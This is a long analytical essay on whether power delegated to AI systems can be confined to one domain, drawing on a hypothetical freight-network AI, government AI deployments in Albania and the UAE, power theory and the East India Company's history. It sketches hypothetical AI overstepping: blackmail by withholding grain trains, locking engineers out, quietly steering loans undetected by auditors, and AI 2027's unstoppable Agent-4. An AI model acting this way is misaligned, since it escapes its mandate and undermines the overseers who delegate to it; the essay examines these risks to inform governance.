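# Can authority delegated to AI be confined to one domain?

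## What it means to delegate one domain, and for authority to leak out of it

Delegating one domain means giving another party the right to decide only one kind of question. Parliaments do this when they leave interest rates to a central bank. Proposals to hand control to AI systems in stages often start with one bounded field, such as scientific research, logistics or the management of an economy, so that a mistake in the first stage stays within that field. This works only if control over one set of decisions does not also bring influence over decisions that nobody delegated.

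Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of the country's freight network. By law the system decides only which freight trains and lorries run, in what order ships unload, and when a line closes for repair. It does the job well. A year later, the defence minister sends it the plan for an exercise in the north before ordering the exercise, and drops whatever the system marks as impractical. The trade minister used to ask which import quotas the ports could handle and now asks which quotas the system would choose. No law has changed, the ministers still sign off on the exercise and the quotas, and the system never asked for a say in either.

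### The terms

The government in this story is the principal, which hands over decisions, and the AI system is the delegate, which receives them. The domain is the set of decisions the delegate may make, here those about running freight. The mandate is the formal statement of that domain and of the conditions under which the delegate acts in it, here the freight law. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines delegation as not only splitting up a task but also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear specifications of roles and boundaries. Accountability is the awkward one to transfer, because a transport minister can lose office if coal runs out in winter, but it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for a scheduling system.

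Authority is the recognised right to decide. Power is the ability to affect what others decide or do, with or without a right to it. Dockers who can close a port have power over trade policy but no authority over it. Leverage is power over a decision outside the domain that comes from a position held inside it. The freight system has a lot of leverage because an army that moves by rail depends on the railway. Leakage is an increase in the delegate's influence over decisions outside the domain, caused by its control inside it. Leverage may have no effect for years, but influence has leaked once the cabinet starts to plan around what the system is likely to do or recommend.

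Strictly speaking, then, influence leaks rather than authority. The defence minister keeps all of their authority, but it has less effect than it did.

Influence outside the domain counts as leakage only if it is "caused by the control it holds inside". Ministers might consult the freight system because its underlying model reasons well about strategy, which isn't leakage, since any other capable model would serve them equally well. It is leakage if they consult the system because it holds the record of every shipment, or because shipments tend to be delayed when a plan is made without it. These causes will be hard to separate with general-purpose models, because the same model may run the trains and draft the defence papers.

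### Three things that resemble leakage

Most cases can be settled by imagining the freight system replaced with another that moves goods equally well but has the opposite leaning on an outside question, such as import quotas. The delegate has influence over the quotas if the replacement would change them, and has none if it wouldn't, however much its work affects the ports.

Some effects outside the domain are only side effects. The system closes a mountain line for six weeks of urgent repairs, and the army postpones its exercise because the tanks cannot get there. Any competent operator in its place would have closed the line too, so the army is adjusting to a fact, as it would to a flood. But if four repair dates were equally good for freight, and the system picked the one that would stop the exercise, it has used its position to settle a military question. The closure looks the same from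 outside in both cases, and an inspector could tell them apart only by knowing which other dates the system had available and why it passed them over.

Formal widening of the mandate is easier to spot than leakage. If parliament amends the freight law so that the system also chooses which containers customs officers open, the system influences more decisions than before, but the new ones are now part of its domain. This is mandate growth. It can also happen without a vote, when everyone tolerates the delegate making decisions that the text of its mandate never gave it (one form of this is called mission creep). If customs officers instead keep the right to choose containers but in practice open only the ones the freight system flags, the domain has stayed the same size and the system's influence has leaked beyond it. Unlike the amendment, the officers' habit has no date, no list of people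 who voted for it, and no vote that a later parliament can reverse.

Open seizure of power is different again, because it removes the other party's authority. For example, the system might lock the ministry's engineers out of the network and announce that border posts will now take orders from it. Blackmail is harder to classify. If the system holds back grain trains until the cabinet signs a trade treaty, the cabinet can still refuse, though the consequences would be terrible, and only its signature makes the treaty law. Under the definitions used here, this is leakage, because the system is using its leverage, but it is very close to seizure. Quieter cases deserve more attention because a government may not notice them, whereas it knows when it is being blackmailed.

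### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

The ministers in the freight story kept every formal right but still gave something away. In the draft *Types of Handoff to AIs* (March 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, defines terms that might describe what they gave away. A handoff of decisions occurs when people let AI systems decide autonomously, or in effect autonomously because the human nominally in the loop approves whatever the system recommends. A handoff of trust occurs when people put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm, so that their safety depends on the systems choosing not to.

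Kokotajlo illustrates the first with a child king who leaves the kingdom to a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, and the example works even if the vizier would give way whenever the king objected. Yet an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban the new religion or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and more or less ignore the king's. The test is whose mind best predicts what the kingdom will do, regardless of who has the formal right to decide. It resembles the replacement test above, except that the king gave the vizier the whole kingdom to manage, while the government gave its delegate only the trains. Leakage would put the railway manager in the vizier's position by extending its authority to the rest of government.

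People can hand over trust and decisions to AI at different times. Kokotajlo's small example of handing over trust is a programmer who has Anthropic's coding tool write most of a codebase, knowing that it could have slipped in security holes unnoticed. The same programmer hands over decisions by no longer choosing file structures and pressing a key to accept whatever the tool suggests. The large examples come from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI system called Agent-4 has worked on the security of its own network and is now designing its successor. By September 2027, no one can stop it if it turns out to be hostile, but for months afterwards human executives and politicians go on arguing and issuing orders, which the AI systems obey. So people can hand over trust long before they hand over decisions. Kokotajlo finds the reverse order possible but hard to picture, since it would take controls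 so good that systems making all the important decisions still could not take over.

The important case for delegation by domain is one where handing over a few decisions requires a lot of trust. Kokotajlo gives the example of a hospital that lets an AI system decide many aspects of its patients' care because it is more competent than the staff. The system makes a limited set of decisions, but it could kill the patients. More generally, call D the set of decisions that the mandate assigns to the delegate, and A the set of things the delegate could do with the access those decisions require. The mandate fixes D, but the trust required depends on A and on how much of the damage anybody could stop in time. To schedule trains, for example, the freight system needs control of the signals and a list of every consignment. A therefore includes using the signals to stop food reaching a city and using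 the list to tell a foreign power where the ammunition is going, though neither act is in D.

A government can therefore draft the freight law as narrowly as it likes without reducing the trust it hands over. Other properties of a task do reduce it. Tomašev and colleagues include verifiability and reversibility among the properties that should govern delegation. Delegation needs almost no trust where anyone can easily check the result, but it needs heavier safeguards where the effects cannot be undone. A second program can check a freight timetable for collisions in seconds, but if deliveries fail and a city goes a week without food, the harm cannot be undone.

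Making the delegate trustworthy doesn't solve the problem either. Kokotajlo gives the analogy of a nonprofit whose board hires a chief executive who will never lie to it and will always obey it, but whose values and appetite for risk differ from the board's. The organisation may still end up somewhere the board never meant it to go. Similarly, if a perfectly honest freight system's advice shaped defence policy, it could steer the army towards whatever is easy to transport.

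Readers of the draft objected, with some justification, to the idea of a trust handoff. One commenter pointed out that all the employees of a company could wreck it if they acted together, yet it would be odd to say that the shareholders have "handed off trust" to them. If the term covers every case in which many parties could do harm by acting together, it applies to almost any automated economy and no longer separates risky plans from sound ones. Kokotajlo admitted some dissatisfaction with the wording but maintained that both handoffs are matters of degree. We can keep what is useful in the idea, without needing a moment at which the handoff "happens", by asking how much harm a delegate could do and how many others would have to join in. Another commenter suggested a further category, "epistemic handoff", for a president who makes every decision personally but bases it on briefings written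 by an AI system. The ministers in the freight story are in nearly the same position.

### What governments have delegated so far

Two governments have given AI systems a place at the cabinet table, and in both cases the title runs ahead of the powers.

Albania's AI minister is called Diella. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that it began as a chatbot, which the national information-society agency produced with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and that the government then gave it the rank of minister. Its field is public procurement, the awarding of state contracts, so it looks like a clear case of delegating one domain. The Albanian public broadcaster still called it "minister" on 17 November 2026, in a report on the launch of a new model for centralised purchasing, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*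 (Kalemi, 2026).

Prime Minister Edi Rama's speech at the same launch shows how little Diella decides. In the government's record of the speech, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama says that work on the new electronic procurement system is only now ready to begin. Diella is still being prepared to supervise technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, and humans are to make the decisions. Gazeta Shqip, in *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* (2026), adds that a second avatar, Gjoni, will soon join Diella, and that losing bidders will be able to go through the paperwork by hand. Accounts of the starting date differ. An undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, says the economy minister is aiming for autumn of the following year, whereas Abc News, in *Fondet do gjurmohen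 nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), reported the minister promising a start "within autumn" in October.

By Kokotajlo's test, anyone who wants to predict the winner of an Albanian tender in late 2026 should study the officials and the bidders. That could change even if the same people keep signing. Whoever writes the specification and sets the price ceiling often determines which firms can win, which leaves little for a human who then picks the best-scoring bid to decide. Rama also wants information about each business to pass through Diella, in a virtual file that would draw on more than 40 public registers and have uses far outside procurement.

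Trusting an AI system also means trusting the people who build and maintain it, and a limit written for the system does not bind them. In Albania, investigators are looking into the agency that developed Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), a report from the news agency EFE on Diella's first anniversary. The reported investigation does not implicate the software.

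The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, gave its system no particular domain. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced in June 2025 that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies from January 2026. It would support decision-making, analyse decisions in real time and give technical advice. The announcement gives it no right to decide anything. *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, in the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, describes the system as having been in place on the federal boards since that January.

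In September 2026 the cabinet also launched a Cabinet AI Advisor, which the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes as 32 specialised advisers. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the cabinet, recommend a course, and track how ministries carry out decisions. At the same meeting the cabinet approved a system for issuing its own decisions with the support of agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out chains of actions by itself. The office speaks of "a governed framework" but leaves out the most important details, namely which decisions go through it and what part humans play. Two weeks later the emirate of Abu Dhabi held its first Executive Council meeting with an agentic platform. AI tools "shaped discussion" of public programmes there, according to The National's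 *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026), and the crown prince approved an expanded liveability strategy and a nurseries project.

The government also plans to let AI make decisions in the administration below the cabinet. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed set a target of moving half of government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* adds that the government will assess ministers and directors general on how well and how quickly they adopt it, so an official who keeps overruling the system may have to justify doing so. Middle East AI News reports that the first four agents appeared in May, and that 50 federal entities began 90-day sprints in June to build their own. According to the newsletter, earlier phases dealt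 with transactional work such as tax audits and procurement, while the newer track uses AI in policymaking, under the motto "human leads, AI enables". The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reports that the government presented FedAI, the platform connected with this track, at a cabinet meeting on 25 November.

Neither country has yet tested whether an AI's authority stays within its domain. Diella has a domain but almost no control over it. The Emirati adviser advises on everything, so its influence has no boundary to cross, and what it has received is close to the commenter's epistemic handoff. The step from tax audits to policy was mandate growth, decided openly. It would also be evidence of leakage only if control over the earlier work had helped bring it about, and the order of events alone doesn't show that.

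### The argument that control cannot be confined

With so little direct evidence from AI, the case for expecting leakage has to rest on a general argument. It has four premises.

1. Control of a domain yields resources, information or the dependence of others.
2. These work outside the domain.
3. The delegate uses them, or others yield to it unasked.
4. Existing limits do not prevent this.

Therefore control cannot be confined to the domain.

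The freight story fits the pattern. Running the network gives the system a record of what every importer buys and leaves the army unable to move without the system. The record is as useful for setting quotas as for loading ships, so ministers consult the system. This complies fully with the law, which forbids the system to decide on defence or trade but doesn't limit its influence on the people who do.

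The argument covers many more cases because of the "or" in its third premise. Even if a well-designed AI system will have no ambitions beyond its task, as a common reply to worries about delegation holds, that rules out only the first half of the premise. Ministers can still defer to a system that has no ambitions. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny after accepting an authority. They worry about AI agents that comply too readily, but ministers can also develop a zone of indifference towards advice that has been right for a year.

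The conclusion, though, is stronger than the premises support. Premise 4 is about the failure of existing limits, which shows only that control is leaking now. To justify "cannot", the argument also needs the premise that no better limit is available. The first premise is also much more plausible for a system that runs the ports, which everybody needs, than for one that catalogues a museum's beetles. Finally, the argument as stated ignores how much influence the system gains. It counts as leakage both a minister consulting the freight system before deciding, which gives the system some influence, and a minister doing whatever it recommends, which gives it nearly all the influence over the decision.

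A more modest version is that, under the limits now in use, control of a domain others rely on brings more influence outside it than the mandate shows. That is harder to refute, and it would still be a problem for a plan to delegate in stages, which assumes that the first stage leaves every later decision as free as before. Both versions depend on the second premise. People in almost any important post accumulate resources, information and others' dependence on them, yet many have found that what made them powerful in the post gave them no influence elsewhere.

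## Does power in one domain convert into power in another?

In *Power* (1938), the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that power should be to the social sciences what energy is to physics. He thought that power takes several forms, including wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence on opinion, and that no one form is the source of the rest. Power continually passes from one form into another. A commander can use an army to gain wealth by conquest, and a rich family can hire soldiers or buy newspapers. Russell wanted social scientists to look for the laws of these transformations.

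If Russell is right that power, like energy, can change from one form into another, the second premise needs little further defence, since whatever a delegate gains inside its domain can turn into something it can use outside. But energy converts at known rates. For example, about 4.2 joules of work will warm a gram of water by one degree Celsius. Neither Russell nor anyone since has found a rate for converting control of newspapers into military power.

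In another respect, the comparison makes conversion look harder than it is. Energy that has become heat is no longer motion, but the freight system's shipment records can inform import quotas and still be used to load ships. Khan (2006), in *Fungibility of Military Power and Imperatives for Small Nations*, repeats the futurist Alvin Toffler's similar point that knowledge, unlike bullets and budgets, does not get used up. A delegate may therefore gain influence outside its domain without giving anything up. This depends on the fungibility of its resources, meaning how well the same resource works in both domains.

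The sociologist Michael Mann also divides power into several forms but claims less about how they are connected. *The Sources of Social Power* (1986–2013) distinguishes four. Ideological power comes from control over beliefs, norms and rituals; economic power from organising production and exchange; military power from organised violence; and political power from the state's central regulation of a territory. Each form has its own organisations, which rarely cover the same territory. The medieval church, for example, reached across many kingdoms that no single army or treasury could unite.

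Mann claims that the four sources of power are distinct, that none is always decisive, and that they "entwine", meaning that each changes the internal structure of the others as well as their direction. For example, a king who needs cannon has to raise taxes and employ officials to collect them, which changes the kind of state he rules. Mann does not claim that whoever holds a lot of one kind of power will acquire the others, or that a given amount of one yields a given amount of another. In his account of medieval Europe, the church's ideological power helped create economic power, because its shared norms helped merchants trade with strangers even where no common ruler could enforce their agreements. But much of the gain went to the merchants rather than the popes.

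So Mann gives good grounds for expecting that an AI system in charge of research will change the economy, and even that economy, culture and state will reinforce one another. But this doesn't show that the system will help decide how they change. Mann's account also leaves open whether the forms of power should be kept separate, as the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that money, office and other goods should be.

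### A bridge hand at the poker table

*Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), by the political scientist David Baldwin, makes the case against conversion. Baldwin treats power as a relation in which one party gets another to do something it would not otherwise do. Saying that somebody has power therefore means little without specifying over whom and in what matter. Baldwin's later handbook chapter, *Power and International Relations*, calls the matter the "scope" of power and the people its "domain", a different use of the word from this report's. Japan may have more influence on economic questions than on military ones, and North Korea the reverse.

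Baldwin argued against calling a state powerful because of what it owns, since resources that help it in one kind of contest may not help in another. He compared the United States in Vietnam to a player with a great bridge hand in a game of poker. After the war, many people had asked how a country with so many soldiers and nuclear weapons could have failed, and blamed its leaders for lacking skill or will.

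Power in one domain can also be a handicap in another. Threatening voters with nuclear attack, Baldwin writes, "is a guarantee of defeat" in a mayoral election in New Haven, and possessing nuclear weapons makes it harder for a country to have one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations. Similarly, if an AI that manages freight had once left a region without fuel, people there might resist its advice on any other question.

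Blaming a lack of will can also explain any outcome after the event, so no outcome counts against it, as Guzzini (2010) points out in *Power analysis*. The claim that control always spreads to other domains can become impossible to refute in the same way. Suppose a delegate runs the railways for ten years and nobody outside the railways defers to it. A defender of the claim can still say that the delegate has not yet chosen to use its power. A testable version would have to specify in advance a decision, who makes it, and what the delegate holds that would change that person's mind.

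Baldwin uses money to show how unusual real convertibility is. The owner of an oilfield can sell it and buy a factory, but a government that can deter a nuclear attack cannot exchange that ability for leadership of the Third World. Baldwin's *Money and Power* (1971) points out that even money has limits, since an American quarter won't work in a French vending machine and some kinds of friendship can't be bought.

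Guzzini finds an early form of this argument in the work of Raymond Aron. Money lets economists compare very different preferences on one scale, but Aron held that power does not provide such a measure in world politics. Realists, who explain world politics by the balance of power among states, replied that diplomats have repeatedly managed to measure one another's strength. Guzzini answers that such measures are conventions, which exist only as long as people agree on them. A single score for an AI delegate's power would have the same weakness, because it would add the delegate's control over the army's timetable to its control over import quotas without a common unit.

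Guzzini warns that this way of thinking may reduce the study of power to particular instances from which nobody can predict anything. Baldwin disagrees, arguing that an analyst can define the situation as broadly or narrowly as the purpose requires. He compares this to judging whether an architect has enough materials, which is easier after finding out whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral.

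None of this proves that power in one domain does not convert into power in another. Baldwin proposed low fungibility as a working assumption that analysts should revise wherever they find evidence against it, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a resource gives power in many domains. That rule is sensible for a scholar explaining past wars. But a government about to give an AI control of its ports has more to lose by wrongly assuming that the AI's leverage is confined to the ports than by wrongly assuming that it extends further.

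Baldwin's article contains an objection to reversing the burden entirely, which is that preparing for the worst case can leave a state worse prepared for more likely ones. For example, a country that stores food in case of a seven-year famine will find it harder to resist poor countries' demands for food aid. Similarly, a government that spends its whole safety budget on a reserve crew to run the trains if the AI system stops may have nobody to check the advice it takes from the system every day.

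### Can soldiers settle questions of money?

Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, argued that military force affects issues unrelated to fighting through spillover and linkage. Spillover occurs when a military encounter changes the political setting in which governments deal with everything else. In a passage that Khan quotes, Art writes of "political shock waves" that travel beyond the military domain. In linkage, a state deliberately makes its conduct on a military issue depend on what another state does about something else.

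Art illustrates the reach of force with a bank's solvency, which, though usually considered a financial matter, also depends on the state using force to deter and stop robbers. This is true, but it is much weaker than what the second premise requires. If a different army protected the vaults equally well but had the opposite opinion about interest rates, the rates would stay the same. Banking depends on force in this example, but that doesn't give the generals any influence over what bankers decide.

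Much spillover is like this, and its direction is also hard to control. Khan suggests that the American invasion of Iraq helped persuade Libya to give up its nuclear ambitions, but also reports the view that a policy of pre-emptive strikes encourages other small states to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Whoever takes military action can't choose which of these effects it has outside the military domain.

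Linkage, in which a state uses its power in one domain to bargain in another, is closer to leakage. In March 1967 Karl Blessing, the president of West Germany's central bank, promised in writing that the bank would not exchange its dollars for American gold. The historian Hubert Zimmermann describes in *Money and Security* (2002) how the promise formed part of the bargaining over keeping American troops in the country. Soldiers stationed there to deter the Soviet Union had helped to settle a question of monetary policy. Guzzini doubts that weapons of mass destruction are much use for changing another state's monetary policy. He is probably right about using them as a threat, but the Americans had leverage in 1967 because they could withdraw their protection.

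The American government had authority over both the troops and the monetary talks, so it could offer one for the other. An AI delegate would find this harder. The freight system takes no part in negotiations about quotas, and it would obviously breach its mandate if it proposed trading punctual trains for a tariff. Its leverage is more likely to work when ministers guess what it would prefer and no one proposes a bargain.

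Art and Baldwin also disagreed about whether force becomes more fungible as a state acquires more of it. Art held that it does. Baldwin replied in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art answered in the same issue of the journal with *Force and fungibility reconsidered*. Baldwin's handbook chapter, which cites his 1999 reply, explains the objection with an analogy. Rich people can buy more than poor people because they have more dollars, not because each dollar is more fungible. Fungibility describes what a given amount of something can do, so having more of it doesn't make it more fungible.

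Baldwin is right about the concept, but that should not much reassure a principal. Baldwin accepts that a party with more resources can influence more people on more issues, and a government has to worry about that total influence when a delegate's operations grow. Art disagrees with Baldwin on other points but, according to Khan, agrees that no political resource is nearly as fungible as money.

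Later writers have looked for evidence by comparing countries. If military protection reliably brought economic favours, countries that depend on the United States for defence should give it better terms than they give others. Drezner (2013), in *Military Primacy Doesn't Pay (Nearly As Much As You Think)*, concluded that policy circles have exaggerated the economic benefits of military hegemony. In a passage that Reason (2013) reprinted, Drezner compares South Korea's trade agreement with the United States, which helps to defend it, with its agreement with the European Union. Each partner got better terms for the exports it cared about more, and most of the remaining terms were roughly the same. The comparison can't show that the Americans had no leverage, because they may have used it to get something other than trade concessions. Drezner found stronger evidence of favouritism in periods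 when two superpowers were competing, which fits the German promise of 1967.

Ross (2018), in *On the fungibility of economic power*, examines conversion in the other direction, asking whether a small state that depends on a great power's market will also align with it militarily. The classic evidence for such a shift comes from Albert Hirschman's study of Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. Ross objects that Germany was also becoming more threatening at the time. By most estimates its military spending rose by more than 700 per cent between 1933 and 1935, and its annual output of military aircraft rose from zero to 1,823. It is therefore impossible to tell from such a case whether trade or fear of Germany's military moved the smaller states.

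Ross therefore turned to maritime East Asian states that had come to depend heavily on the Chinese market while the United States still dominated the surrounding seas. Ross argues that economic dependence alone did not bring them into line with China on security. Dependence may still deter more effectively than it compels. In Ross's example, Taiwan's dependence on the mainland's economy may be enough to deter a declaration of independence but not enough to compel unification. Similarly, the defence minister in the freight story drops plans that the system marks as impractical but does not yet adopt the plans it prefers.

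A country can also use its wealth to buy weapons, which Ross does not dispute. But even this requires a decision and often takes a long time. The political scientist Joseph Nye points out in Project Syndicate's *Has Economic Power Replaced Military Might?* that the American economy had been the world's largest for seven decades when the country became a military superpower.

### Who ran New Haven

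States have no government above them, so they may be a poor guide to a delegate that works under one. The best-known study of the question inside a single political system is *Who Governs?* (1961), in which the political scientist Robert Dahl looked for a group that ran everything in New Haven, Connecticut, and did not find one. He chose three issue areas: urban redevelopment, public education and the parties' nominations for office. He reconstructed the important decisions in each, largely from interviews and records, and identified as leaders the people who had successfully initiated a proposal or blocked someone else's.

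With few exceptions, a leader in one area had little direct influence in the other two. Leaders in different areas also tended to come from different parts of society. The main exception was the mayor, Richard Lee, whose office gave him a part in all three.

Until the 1840s, by Dahl's account, the same patrician families had most of the town's wealth, education, social standing and public offices. Dahl called this pattern cumulative inequality. By the 1950s the inequalities were dispersed, so that people with plenty of one resource were often short of others. Whether power in one domain converts into power in another may therefore depend on the society as much as on the resource.

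Dahl's method could miss some kinds of influence. According to Baldwin's handbook chapter, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized it for overlooking people who keep an issue off the agenda, and Steven Lukes later added that power can also work by shaping what others want. In Dahl's own account of redevelopment, the business leaders on the mayor's advisory commission hardly ever opposed a proposal, but Dahl also remarked that Lee was skilful at estimating what they would accept. If Lee dropped plans because the commission would have objected, its members had influence that counting proposals and vetoes would attribute to the mayor.

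The sociologist G. William Domhoff reexamined the case in *Who Really Rules?* (1978), using Dahl's interviews and documents Dahl had not used. He concluded that business leaders and Yale University had been pressing for redevelopment before Lee took it up. Dahl had identified the city's social elite by its invitations to exclusive balls. Domhoff also looked at club membership and found many more connections between the social and business elites than Dahl had reported.

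If Domhoff is right, economic power converted into political power on the issue that mattered most to people with money in downtown property. That doesn't mean they could also have run the schools, and many had little reason to try, since, as Dahl noted, they often lived in the suburbs or sent their children to private schools. The small overlap among leaders may therefore reflect what they wanted as well as what they could do. New Haven is good evidence that influence need not spread by itself, but weaker evidence that it would have stayed in one domain if its holders had wanted more of it.

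### What the candidate domains would supply

Baldwin accepted that some means of power are less specialised than others. In a ranking by how many situations, people and questions each works on, Baldwin would expect money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises to come near the top, and two-headed goats, smog, hula hoops and asses' jawbones near the bottom. The ranking is an informed guess, not a measurement, but it gives a government something to check before it delegates scientific research, logistics or economic management.

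Time is the least useful of the four for telling these domains apart. It matters in politics because most people have little to spare, so anyone who can read every file has an advantage. An AI system could read every file in any post, so a domain adds to this advantage only if it comes with computing hardware that the system can use for other work.

Control of logistics would mainly let an AI system make credible threats and promises. A general who has seen the system keep its delivery dates for two years will plan an operation around the next date it gives. The general also knows what a stoppage would do, even if the system has never mentioned one. Its shipment records would also be useful for tax, trade and policing, but of little help in reforming divorce law. The system would have little money to offer unless its mandate let it set freight charges.

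An AI system that ran scientific research would have a great deal of information, but much of it would have little political use. A new catalyst, for example, matters to chemical firms but gives the system no influence over a town planning committee, and others can use the result once it is published. The system would gain more from knowing results before anyone else, or from being the only party able to tell whether a result is correct. Its threats would usually be weak, because most ministries can tolerate a pause in research. They would be stronger in fields such as weapons design and code-breaking, where a discovery can itself be used to coerce people.

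Economic management could supply money, information about every firm, and a credible threat to cut off credit, which makes it the riskiest of the three by Baldwin's ranking. But money converts easily into other kinds of power only for someone who is free to spend it. A delegate that sets interest rates moves enormous sums but cannot use them to buy a newspaper, whereas one that awards subsidies can favour the newspaper's owner. The risk therefore depends on how freely the mandate lets the delegate choose who receives money and on what conditions.

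## Resources: what control of an economy can buy elsewhere

A delegate with money to hand out can affect decisions outside its domain without breaking any rule, because the money is also useful elsewhere. It can spend the money, choose who receives it, or save it for later. This resource channel usually involves money, but land, jobs and computing hardware work in the same way.

### An AI that lends, buys and invests

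Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of the state investment bank and public purchasing, with a mandate to raise long-run growth. The system approves loans, awards contracts and decides where to build. It has no instructions about elections, defence or the law.

The system's lending will still affect elections, defence and the courts. If it funds a battery factory that opens in a marginal constituency in spring, the local member may keep their seat in autumn. If it stops lending to the only firm that makes artillery shells, because shells earn little in peacetime, the defence ministry may have to buy them abroad ten years later. And if it lends only to firms that send disputes with their staff to private arbitration, the labour courts will lose most of their cases, though parliament never voted to close them.

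Some of this is only a side effect of seeking growth, since any lender with that aim might have dropped the shell-maker. The factory is harder to judge, because growth forecasts are rough. Suppose 1,000 firms apply for loans and the bank can fund 300. The system rates 200 applications as clearly good and 500 as clearly bad. The other 300 are too close to rank, and it can fund 100 of them. A third of the bank's loans then depend on something other than forecast growth, perhaps the order of the applications or a slight preference that the system picked up in training. Even if all 100 of those loans went to marginal constituencies, an auditor who checked only the bank's returns would see nothing wrong.

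The government could make the bank draw lots among the 300. That would help, but the system also makes the forecasts, so it would still decide which firms entered the draw.

If the mandate also lets the bank keep its profits, each good year gives the system more to lend without a vote in parliament, and the annual budget no longer limits its lending. The English East India Company escaped the limits of its principal's budget in much the same way.

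### From a trading charter to an empire

On 31 December 1600 Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants, the East India Company, a monopoly of English trade with Asia. The Crown was the principal, the Company was its delegate, and trade was the domain. According to an editor's note to the *Charter of the East India Company*, the Company's Dutch rival received explicit powers to wage war and conduct diplomacy, which put the English at a disadvantage.

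The Company therefore first went beyond what its charter had provided for when it used armed force. Its ships fought the Portuguese off Surat as early as 1612, and its merchants later fortified some of their trading posts. In 1661 the Crown expanded the Company's mandate to match, with a new charter that let it send warships and soldiers to protect its posts and make war on non-Christian rulers. The army stayed small for almost another century, with only a few thousand men in 1750, because trade had to pay for it.

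However, money from trade could already buy influence in London. In 1695 a parliamentary inquiry found that the Company's spending on gifts to people in power had reached nearly £90,000 in 1693, when rival merchants were trying to break its monopoly.

In 1756 Siraj ud-Daula, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta after a quarrel partly about its fortifications. Robert Clive retook the town and in June 1757 defeated the nawab at Plassey, with about 3,000 men against a much larger army. Clive had made a deal with one of the nawab's generals, Mir Jafar, who held his troops back and became the next nawab. The Company's charters allowed it to fight a war, but none had provided for it to choose the ruler of a province. AM Digital's *Thematic Areas*, a guide to the Company's records, describes it at this point as "a quasi-sovereign power" as well as a business.

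The Company won again at Buxar in 1764, and in August 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The grant came from the emperor and not from the Crown, so the Company now had a source of authority that its principal did not control.

In a letter to the directors that September, Clive said he expected revenue of about 250 lakh rupees in the coming year (a lakh is 100,000). Civil and military costs in peacetime would take at most 60 lakh, the nawab's allowance 42 lakh and the emperor's tribute 26 lakh. That left 122 lakh, which Clive put at £1,650,900. At the same exchange rate, the whole revenue came to about £3.4 million, roughly a third of what the British government raised.

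On these figures the surplus was twice the cost of the administration and army combined. The Company could use taxes to pay soldiers, use the soldiers to take territory, and tax that territory. It could do this quickly because India had a large market in trained soldiers, which made it easier to turn money into military force there than it would be in most countries today. William Dalrymple's history *The Anarchy* (2019) puts the Company's army at about 200,000 by 1803, twice the size of Britain's.

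Control of revenue also led to control of law. The office of diwan traditionally included civil justice, and from 1772 the Company's tax collectors presided over civil courts. Until then, the Company had left most of the governing to the nawab. So when famine struck Bengal in 1769–70 and killed at least a million people, the nawab was responsible for governing without the revenue, which the Company controlled.

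Clive's surplus did not last, and by 1773 the Company needed a loan of £1.4 million from the British government. Parliament took the opportunity to pass the Regulating Act, which created a governor-general with a council of four, set up a supreme court in Calcutta and banned officials from accepting presents. The ban followed a select committee's finding that Bengal's princes and other inhabitants had paid out more than £5.9 million between 1757 and 1766, not counting a separate grant to Clive. The Act also required the directors to pass on to ministers, within fourteen days, what their officials in India reported about revenue, war and government. But the reports took about six months to arrive by sea, and the Act gave the new council the powers that the old one had been exercising without defining how far the Company's authority in Bengal extended.

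London had little control over the first governor-general, Warren Hastings. In 1776, when he was being outvoted on the council, he gave agents in England conditional authority to offer his resignation. The directors accepted it and began to arrange a successor. By then a death on the council had given Hastings the casting vote. He disowned the resignation, obtained an opinion from the supreme court judges that it was invalid, and stayed until 1785.

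Parliament tried again in 1784 with Pitt's India Act, which put a government Board of Control over the directors and declared schemes of conquest repugnant to the nation's wishes, honour and policy. Some of the Company's largest conquests followed under Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, who could start a war with money from Indian taxes and loans and explain it to London afterwards. Parliament had more success in restricting the Company's trade, ending its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and stopping it trading altogether from 1833. The Company had then lost the only domain that the charter of 1600 gave it, but it went on governing India until the Crown took over in 1858, after the rebellion of the previous year and 85 years after the Regulating Act.

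The case is strong evidence that a delegate with its own revenue can outgrow a written mandate, but weaker evidence that money alone was responsible. The Company had soldiers before it collected taxes, and it won Plassey largely through a conspiracy. Its principal was also half-hearted about confining it. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, and Clive and others who had grown rich in India sat in the House of Commons, so Parliament would have had to give up some of the proceeds to confine the Company.

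### Deference without a threat

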